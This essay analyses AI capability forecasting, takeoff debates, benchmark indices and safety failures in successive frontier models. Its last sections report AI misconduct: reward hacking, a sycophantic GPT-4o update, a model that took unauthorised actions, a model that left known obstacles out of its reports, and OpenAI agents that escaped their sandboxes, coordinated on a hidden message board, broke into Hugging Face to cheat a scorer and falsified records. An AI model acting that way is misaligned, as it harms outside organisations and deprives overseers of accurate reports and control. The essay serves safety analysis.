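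This partly answers the complaint that people find the right smooth measure only after a jump, because anyone with a worked solution can now construct such a measure beforehand. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested existing models, and their main comparisons left out cases where every model in a family failed the unaided test or every model had some success. Their best result also relied on help from a stronger model that had seen the solution, and a frontier developer may not have a stronger model to use. It's also unclear what a worked solution would be for an ability like deceiving an overseer over many weeks.

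Forecasts based on small models are also noisy, since a small model may perform poorly just because its training settings were poor. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 finished training runs and asked 11 language models to forecast them from the first 20%. A forecast scored 0 if it did no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 if it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the best curve-fitting program at 0.62. On noisier reinforcement learning rewards, it scored 0.43 to the program's 0.13. No method could reliably identify the runs that would later fail. These failures were technical rather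 than safety-related, but the results suggest that forecasts work best when the early curve already shows most of what follows.

### Curves that met later models

OpenAI made one of the few advance forecasts of an ability from a scaling curve. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This forecast is better evidence than any backtest, but it covers only one skill, which smaller models already had to some degree.

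*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* came close to an advance forecast by splitting openly available models by date. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would not exceed. It fitted this limit to one period's releases and checked it against the next period's. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the limit.

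This test is less demanding than it sounds, because most of the periods lasted three months and the researchers compared models only at levels of compute that earlier releases had already covered. A single limit that ignored compute did only somewhat worse, with an average error of 3.6 points against 2.2. The failure on mathematics is more informative. Post-training greatly improves mathematical reasoning, so developers could raise scores without using more pretraining compute, and a curve based on that compute would not predict the improvement.

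### How far off the experts were

One of the largest recorded errors by human forecasters was also in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, another "Concrete Problems" author, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, where the best result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading inputs.

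The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Google had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Forecasters who extrapolated from existing scores would not have accounted for the extra training or the repeated answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record on other questions. It asked about three language benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. The specialists gave average probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models had reached by mid-2025. The superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%, so their general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI.

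The institute's later expert panel made a similar error. Its median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. The benchmark's problem set changes over time, so part of this gap may be because the scored problems differed from those the panel had in mind.

In most of these errors, AI improved faster than the typical forecaster expected. The errors are not independent, since several concern mathematics, and a few surprising advances could explain many of them. People have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI's effect on a profession depends on much more than benchmark scores, so forecasts about it may go wrong for different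 reasons.

Longer forecasts have moved in the same direction as the errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models under human direction, found that expected dates for AGI had become earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. In one survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, so the dates themselves deserve little weight.

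The direction of the revisions is more informative. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier should move it now. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates suggest but don't prove that the original forecasts were too late, since the new ones could be too early. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated anyone is.

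### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

The best-known attempt to test rival views of takeoff by prediction began with Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). The essay defined slow takeoff as a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles, before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

World output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. It now grows about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes more than two decades to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than current growth. If annual growth rose through 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, output would more than double over those four years, which would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. A jump from 3% to 100% would not count. Output would also double over the four years ending with the jump, but those four years would not be over before the one-year doubling began.

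Christiano argued that because many people compete to profit from AI, somebody should build a system that already has a large effect before anyone builds a slightly better one that transforms the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, disputed this in long online conversations with him in late 2021, which MIRI published. Yudkowsky argued that a modest change may cross an important threshold, as in human evolution. Human brains are larger than those of chimpanzees but broadly similar in design, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities and would collect the easy gains along the way.

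Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether economic output would reflect AI progress. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from transforming output much before very powerful systems arrived. If he is right, the world could fail Christiano's test even though AI capability had grown smoothly, so the test does not measure whether capability growth is approximately continuous. Output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, and the test remains unresolved.

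Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term question they disagreed on, because their views implied similar things about the next few years. They eventually found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano set out both positions in a February 2022 post and said how he would change his mind if he lost.

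In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The forecaster who had given this unlikely event the higher probability deserved credit.

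Bayes' rule shows how much credit. The odds between two views should change by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result:

new odds = old odds × (16% / 8%) = old odds × 2

An AI reaching gold doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had considered both views equally likely should now favour his by two to one, and someone who had favoured Christiano's by four to one should still favour it, but by two to one. The factor may be somewhat larger than two because Yudkowsky said "at least" 16%. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, so roughly eight such results would be needed to cancel one success.

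This calculation depends on the two percentages following from the two theories of takeoff, and they did so only loosely. Someone could believe in gradual progress and still expect a gold medal by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, specialists on average gave gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so Christiano's error was common. He still considered the question relevant, and had written that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet would justify.

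The path to gold was also less abrupt than the forecasts might suggest. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they needed up to three days for some problems and people had to translate the questions into formal language. A seven-point improvement the next year raised the result from silver to gold. The result shows that Christiano expected this ability too late, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the ability arrived in a jump.

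### What planning can rely on

Developers can predict average performance on familiar tests reasonably well if they keep the training recipe fixed. Owen's method would be off by about 6 points after a tenfold increase in compute, which is about 20 months of growth in the largest training runs. Over the same period, a forecast for a typical single task would be off by about 18 points, even with the same recipe. Newer methods can probably reduce that error for tasks that somebody has thought of and can write out a solution to, but only backtests support them so far.

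The date an ability will arrive is harder to predict, because it also depends on how fast companies spend money and on ideas nobody has had yet. Forecasters have mostly expected abilities to arrive later than they did, which is the more dangerous error for safety planning. A laboratory that starts work on a safeguard when experts say an ability is two years away may not finish before the ability arrives.

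The iteration premise can hold even if forecasts are poor, as long as developers discover an ability after training a model but before releasing it widely. This requires good tests and the willingness to wait for the results. Forecasts matter most for safeguards that take longer to build than the next model, and for abilities that could do harm while developers are still testing for them.

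## The record of frontier releases since 2020

Poor forecasts matter less if each new system is only a little better than the last and developers have time to examine it. Since GPT-4, most new leading models have been small improvements on broad measures of capability. The first reasoning models were a larger improvement, and GPT-4 itself was probably a larger one still. A typical leading model now stays ahead for only weeks, compared with almost a year for GPT-4.

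### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the meantime, Google and DeepMind built stronger models than GPT-3, including Chinchilla and PaLM, but outsiders could not use them. OpenAI offered improved versions of GPT-3 under the name GPT-3.5 and put one into ChatGPT in November 2022.

Epoch AI tracks which model leads on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines over 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

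OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1 and its early versions, o1-mini and o1-preview. It trained them with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table lists the successive leaders by the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Gain over previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
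| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
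| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
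| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The median gain is about 2 points. The steps to o1-mini and o1 account for about a third of the whole rise since GPT-4.

Seven weeks is probably too short an estimate of how often a substantially new system appears. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of lead, even one well inside the margin of error. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160, but another edition of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Some leaders are also variants of the model before them, such as o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute on each answer.

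According to the September data, the lead did not change again that summer. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it a score of 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. According to Reuters and 9to5Google, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

### How the index combines benchmarks

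No single benchmark can cover the whole period, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the index joins benchmarks together using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, the model is

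expected score = σ(s(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- s is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases.

The method estimates benchmark difficulties and model capabilities together, by comparing models tested on some of the same benchmarks. The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

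On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.3, models with capabilities of 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160 would score about 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. At 14 index points a year, going from 5% to 95% takes about 17 months. If the slope is 0.6, it takes under nine months. Steady growth in the index is therefore compatible with rapid gains on individual benchmarks, and a benchmark's slope partly determines how abrupt those gains look.

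A slope of 0.3 is realistic, since two results reported by Epoch AI imply about that value. GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini, about 3 points higher on the index, scored 19%.

Like average loss, the index can hide a large gain in one skill. Specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices by domain, which can differ from the general one by several points.

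Old scores also change as benchmarks and models enter the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one recent expansion added seven new benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in how the index handles perfect scores. The curve relating capability to benchmark score never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability and has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. On a benchmark with slope 0.3, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by almost 8 points. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but it is largest for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

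### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Two points on the index mean little by themselves. A common way to judge a jump is to ask how long earlier progress would have taken to produce it:

length of jump = gain in points / earlier points per year

o1-preview scored 135.8, which is 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though OpenAI released it only 12 weeks later. The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and trend lines. The paces in the first, third and fifth rows are calculated here from its scores.

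| Baseline | Points per year | Length of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 23 months |
| Trend for leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6 | About a year |
| The same models without GPT-4 | 11 | 6 months |
| Trend for leading reasoning models | 14 | 5 months |
| LLaMA-65B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | Under 5 months |

Measuring the pace of progress from GPT-4 makes it look as if nearly two years of progress arrived in 12 weeks. Starting from LLaMA-65B, which Meta released only 18 days before GPT-4, reduces that to less than five months. Both are poor starting points. LLaMA-65B was not the best model of its time. GPT-4 was well above the trend when it came out and nobody passed it for a year, so progress measured from it looks unusually slow.

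Starting at GPT-4 also leaves out the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The September table has no score for the original GPT-3.5, but a version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 113, which suggests that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor by roughly 13 points. This estimate is very uncertain, but even half that gain would match the largest later step. Anyone who uses the index to argue that capability has never jumped therefore needs to justify starting the count just after what may have been the biggest jump.

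The margins of error make the calculation even less reliable. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was 121, progress up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was over 7 points a year, and the o1-preview jump equals nearly ten months of progress at that rate. If it was 130, there was no progress over that period, and the jump can't be expressed in months of progress.

The right baseline for judging whether o1-preview was surprising in September 2024 is the pace of progress up to then. Comparing its gain with the later pace of 14 points a year shows how ordinary such a gain has become since. Reasoning models helped set that later pace, so using it to prove that their arrival was unremarkable would be circular.

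Even with the earlier trend as the baseline, the break was hard to see at first. o1-preview and o1-mini both fell within the 90% range for the next leading non-reasoning model, but o1 was clearly above it in December 2024. Epoch calculated that range later, using data up to February 2025, so anyone judging in September 2024 had even less evidence.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Its *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The two estimates are close, so the recent pace is fairly well established.

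The earlier pace is much less certain, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Nine non-reasoning models took the lead in their category between February 2024 and February 2025, after GPT-4 lost it. A straight line through their scores rises by about 11 points a year, compared with 6 for the line that includes GPT-4. Most of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year therefore depends on one unusually strong model at the start. Some of the later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from methods or data that came out of work on reasoning, so 11 points a year may overstate how fast scores would have risen without that work.

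An earlier analysis provides better evidence of acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and extended the index back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. It still found evidence that the index rose faster after reasoning models arrived, and some of the other measures also showed a break.

The trend since then has predicted the next leader's score well. Extending the line for reasoning models to 3 September 2026 gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This was an easy test, because the forecast extended only three months past the last leader used to fit the line. Still, a developer who planned for a system of about that general strength would have been right.

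### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures capability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon still fails half of one-hour tasks, so it is not reliable on tasks of that length.

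METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

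Whether GPT-5 was ahead of the trend also depends on the baseline. Its horizon was 3.6 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, an increase of about 1.8 doublings in 164 days. That increase would take a year at one doubling every 196 days, but 163 days at one doubling every 89 days.

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For example, suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. The 50% point then lies beyond every task in the set, so its position depends on the fitted curve's slope, β. The horizon is about 47 hours if β is 0.9 and about 79 hours if β is 0.6. A few lucky or unlucky runs could change the slope by that much.

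As a result, METR's data can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026. Longer tests should help. Epoch AI and METR have built MirrorCode, in which a model may work for weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The best score by July 2026 was 56%.

A steady doubling time is also smooth only on a logarithmic scale, where going from 8 minutes to 16 counts as the same step as going from 8 hours to 16. The second step probably matters more for safety, because a system that can complete a day's work unsupervised has far more opportunity to do harm before anyone checks on it.

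### Hard benchmarks rise faster

Results on individual benchmarks look much less gradual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The gains were larger on two other hard benchmarks.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

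Over the same period the index changed much less. GPT-6 Astra is about 12 points above Claude Opus 4.6, less than a year of progress at the recent pace. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.48, a 12-point gain would raise the score from 0.5% to 62.7%. A steep benchmark could therefore explain the whole change between March and September, but it can't fully explain the intermediate result. The same curve would have put Claude Opus 5 at about 11%, and it scored 30%. Developers may have started training for this kind of task once the benchmark was public, or Claude Opus 5 may have happened to be strong at it.

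The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can keep in memory and how it acts. This harness treats all companies' models alike, so it gives the fairest comparison with earlier results. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. A chart comparing this result with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% would show a jump of about 70 points, but more than half of it would come from the change of harness.

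62.7% is the more appropriate measure of how much GPT-6 Astra improves on its predecessors. The higher score, 99.9%, is still a better guide to what users could do with the model, because they can add software of their own. Shah and colleagues had warned about such gains from changes made after training.

A different problem with FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, is that its question set has changed. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

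The two scores come from different tests, so the gain is not exactly 93 points. Some of the stored answers in the original set were wrong, so correct answers could have been marked wrong, but this can explain only a small part of the change. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the launch score would have been about 9% of the rest, and the gain would still be close to 90 points. At least nine models took the lead on Epoch's index during those 14 months, so the gain may have come in several steps.

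Researchers usually build a hard benchmark from tasks that current models fail, so its first scores are near zero and can only rise. This makes progress look more abrupt on hard benchmarks than it would on a random selection of tasks. The index has the opposite bias, because averaging over many benchmarks smooths out sudden gains on any one of them. A developer worried about a particular dangerous ability may get a better warning from the hard benchmarks of how fast it could arrive.

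### How large the steps were relative to inputs

Shah and colleagues define approximate continuity in terms of gains relative to compute, data and research effort. Reasoning models are the most serious challenge to it in this record. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by further training the same base model in reasoning. Epoch AI scores R1 6.6 points higher than V3.

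Epoch AI estimates that later versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, a difference of about 20%, and R1 was still ahead by about 5 points. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, 20% more compute would lower pretraining loss by less than 1%. The comparison is a little unfair because R1 also uses more compute whenever it answers, but it still suggests that a new training method can produce a large gain for a small addition to training compute.

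Total compute is a poor guide to capability across companies. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Its firmer estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as much, yet Kimi K2.5 scored about a point higher. Better methods and data, and perhaps learning from other companies' models, must explain most of the difference.

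Defenders of approximate continuity can reply that research effort is also an input, and that reasoning models followed years of work on reinforcement learning. They may be right, but nobody has a good measure of research effort, so there is no curve to check for jumps. If any unexpected gain can be credited to unmeasured research, the continuity assumption becomes very hard to refute. It is fair to call the reasoning models a moderate jump relative to compute, but the evidence is not enough to tell whether they were a jump relative to all inputs.

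The gain that came with o1 meets two of Shah and colleagues' conditions for tolerable surprises quite well, because it was not enormous and the index shows only one such episode after GPT-4. It fits less well with the condition that surprises should be narrow, since o1 was almost 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index that covers many kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains, so models that improve in one area have usually improved in others too.

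### How large the steps were for each developer

The industry's leading score has moved in small, frequent steps, which gives a developer little time with each system. If a company needs three months to understand and fix a new kind of failure, about two new leading models will typically appear in that time. The company can still finish studying the older model, but people will already be using its successors when the results arrive.

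The steps between one developer's models can be much larger than the industry's, and they matter more for carry-over because a company knows its own models best. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 150.0 to 161.6 in eight months, in steps of 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later, a gain almost as large as the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Meta could learn from what other companies had published about stronger models, but its experience with Llama 4 was a much weaker guide to Muse Spark than Anthropic's experience with one Opus model was to the next.

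### What public releases hide

Release dates show when the public got access to a model, which can be long after the developer did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. It announced o3 in December 2024, three days after releasing o1, but didn't release o3 until April 2025. If the announced version was about as strong as the released one, OpenAI's best model in December 2024 was more than 4 points ahead of any released model. In that case, a record based on release dates understates the rise in 2024 and overstates it in early 2025.

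The index omits some models. Epoch AI's data include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score, although METR's result suggests that it was among the most capable models of its time. The index also doesn't show when a company discovered a new training method. Outsiders saw the effect of reasoning training when o1-preview appeared, but OpenAI's researchers had presumably seen it develop over a series of smaller experiments.

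Companies also disclose less about what goes into training their models than they used to. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training compute but not GPT-4's, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the recent closed models. Outsiders therefore have poor data on how capability varies with compute, though they have a long record of how it has changed over time.

Developers may see smaller steps between models than outsiders do, because they also have access to unreleased models. But this helps only if they study those models for safety and share their findings with others.

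## Safety failures and fixes in successive models

Gradual progress gives developers a chance to find problems in one model and fix them before they build the next, and they have often done so since 2016. But in 2026 several of the largest AI companies learned that their agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier.

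These cases test carry-over by showing whether people first saw the failure in a weaker system or in a test, and whether the fix held in later models. They also test recoverability by showing how long the failure went unnoticed and whether people could undo the damage.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended, is the clearest case of a 2016 warning that came true. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They thought developers could correct it in simple systems by ordinary iteration. For example, if an advertising system has a broken feedback loop, its owner loses some revenue and replaces the system. But they warned that reward hacking often goes undetected inside a larger system, and that it might become more severe in agents that act over longer periods.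 An agent that has found an easy source of reward will also tend to keep exploiting it.

In a well-known example from that time, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this example to explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, but the hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke through the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

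Researchers had therefore seen this failure in very weak systems ten years before it led to a serious break-in, and could study it with few resources, as the iteration premise predicts. But patching one loophole doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for others. OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks. Yet during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, training reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, and these attempts became more frequent.

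### Learning from human feedback

One early response to badly specified rewards was to have people judge a system's behaviour instead of writing a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips and asked which behaviour they preferred. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

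The weaknesses of training with human feedback appeared early and did no harm. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people judged summaries to be worse if training pushed too hard for high scores from the reward model. They used a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT used a similar method. This example fits the iteration premise best of those discussed here, because researchers improved the method over several generations by finding flaws in weaker systems.

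People also tend to reward agreement, so the method can make a model sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the other results looked good.

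OpenAI noticed the failure within days and could restore the previous version, but this did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. The fix seems to have lasted, at least partly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on its own tests. The warning from earlier models was less useful than it could have been because OpenAI had not turned it into a test that could stop a release.

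### Fixing a model before release

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns based on internal tests. The model was much better at completing tasks, but it also did things it was not authorised to do. OpenAI found this before releasing the model to the public.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had kept the worse-behaved model off the market, but the delay did not produce a model clearly better behaved than the one already on sale.

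Automation might help developers fix more problems in the short time between models. In an August 2026 study, AI agents that carry out research tasks mitigated ten target alignment failures. This is encouraging evidence about how quickly developers could fix known problems. In the 2026 break-ins, however, most of the delay came before anyone understood there was a problem.

### The Hugging Face breach

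OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, and most were not supposed to communicate with each other or use the internet, but they found ways to do both.

The first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software service. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team observed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Their staff had rebuilt the service by 8 July, which wiped the board. Agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet the same day.

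They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

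The test encouraged the agents to cheat. It had 898 tasks, and before the breach OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so none of this improved their scores.

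METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, while some refused to take part. The most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, but the falsifications were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

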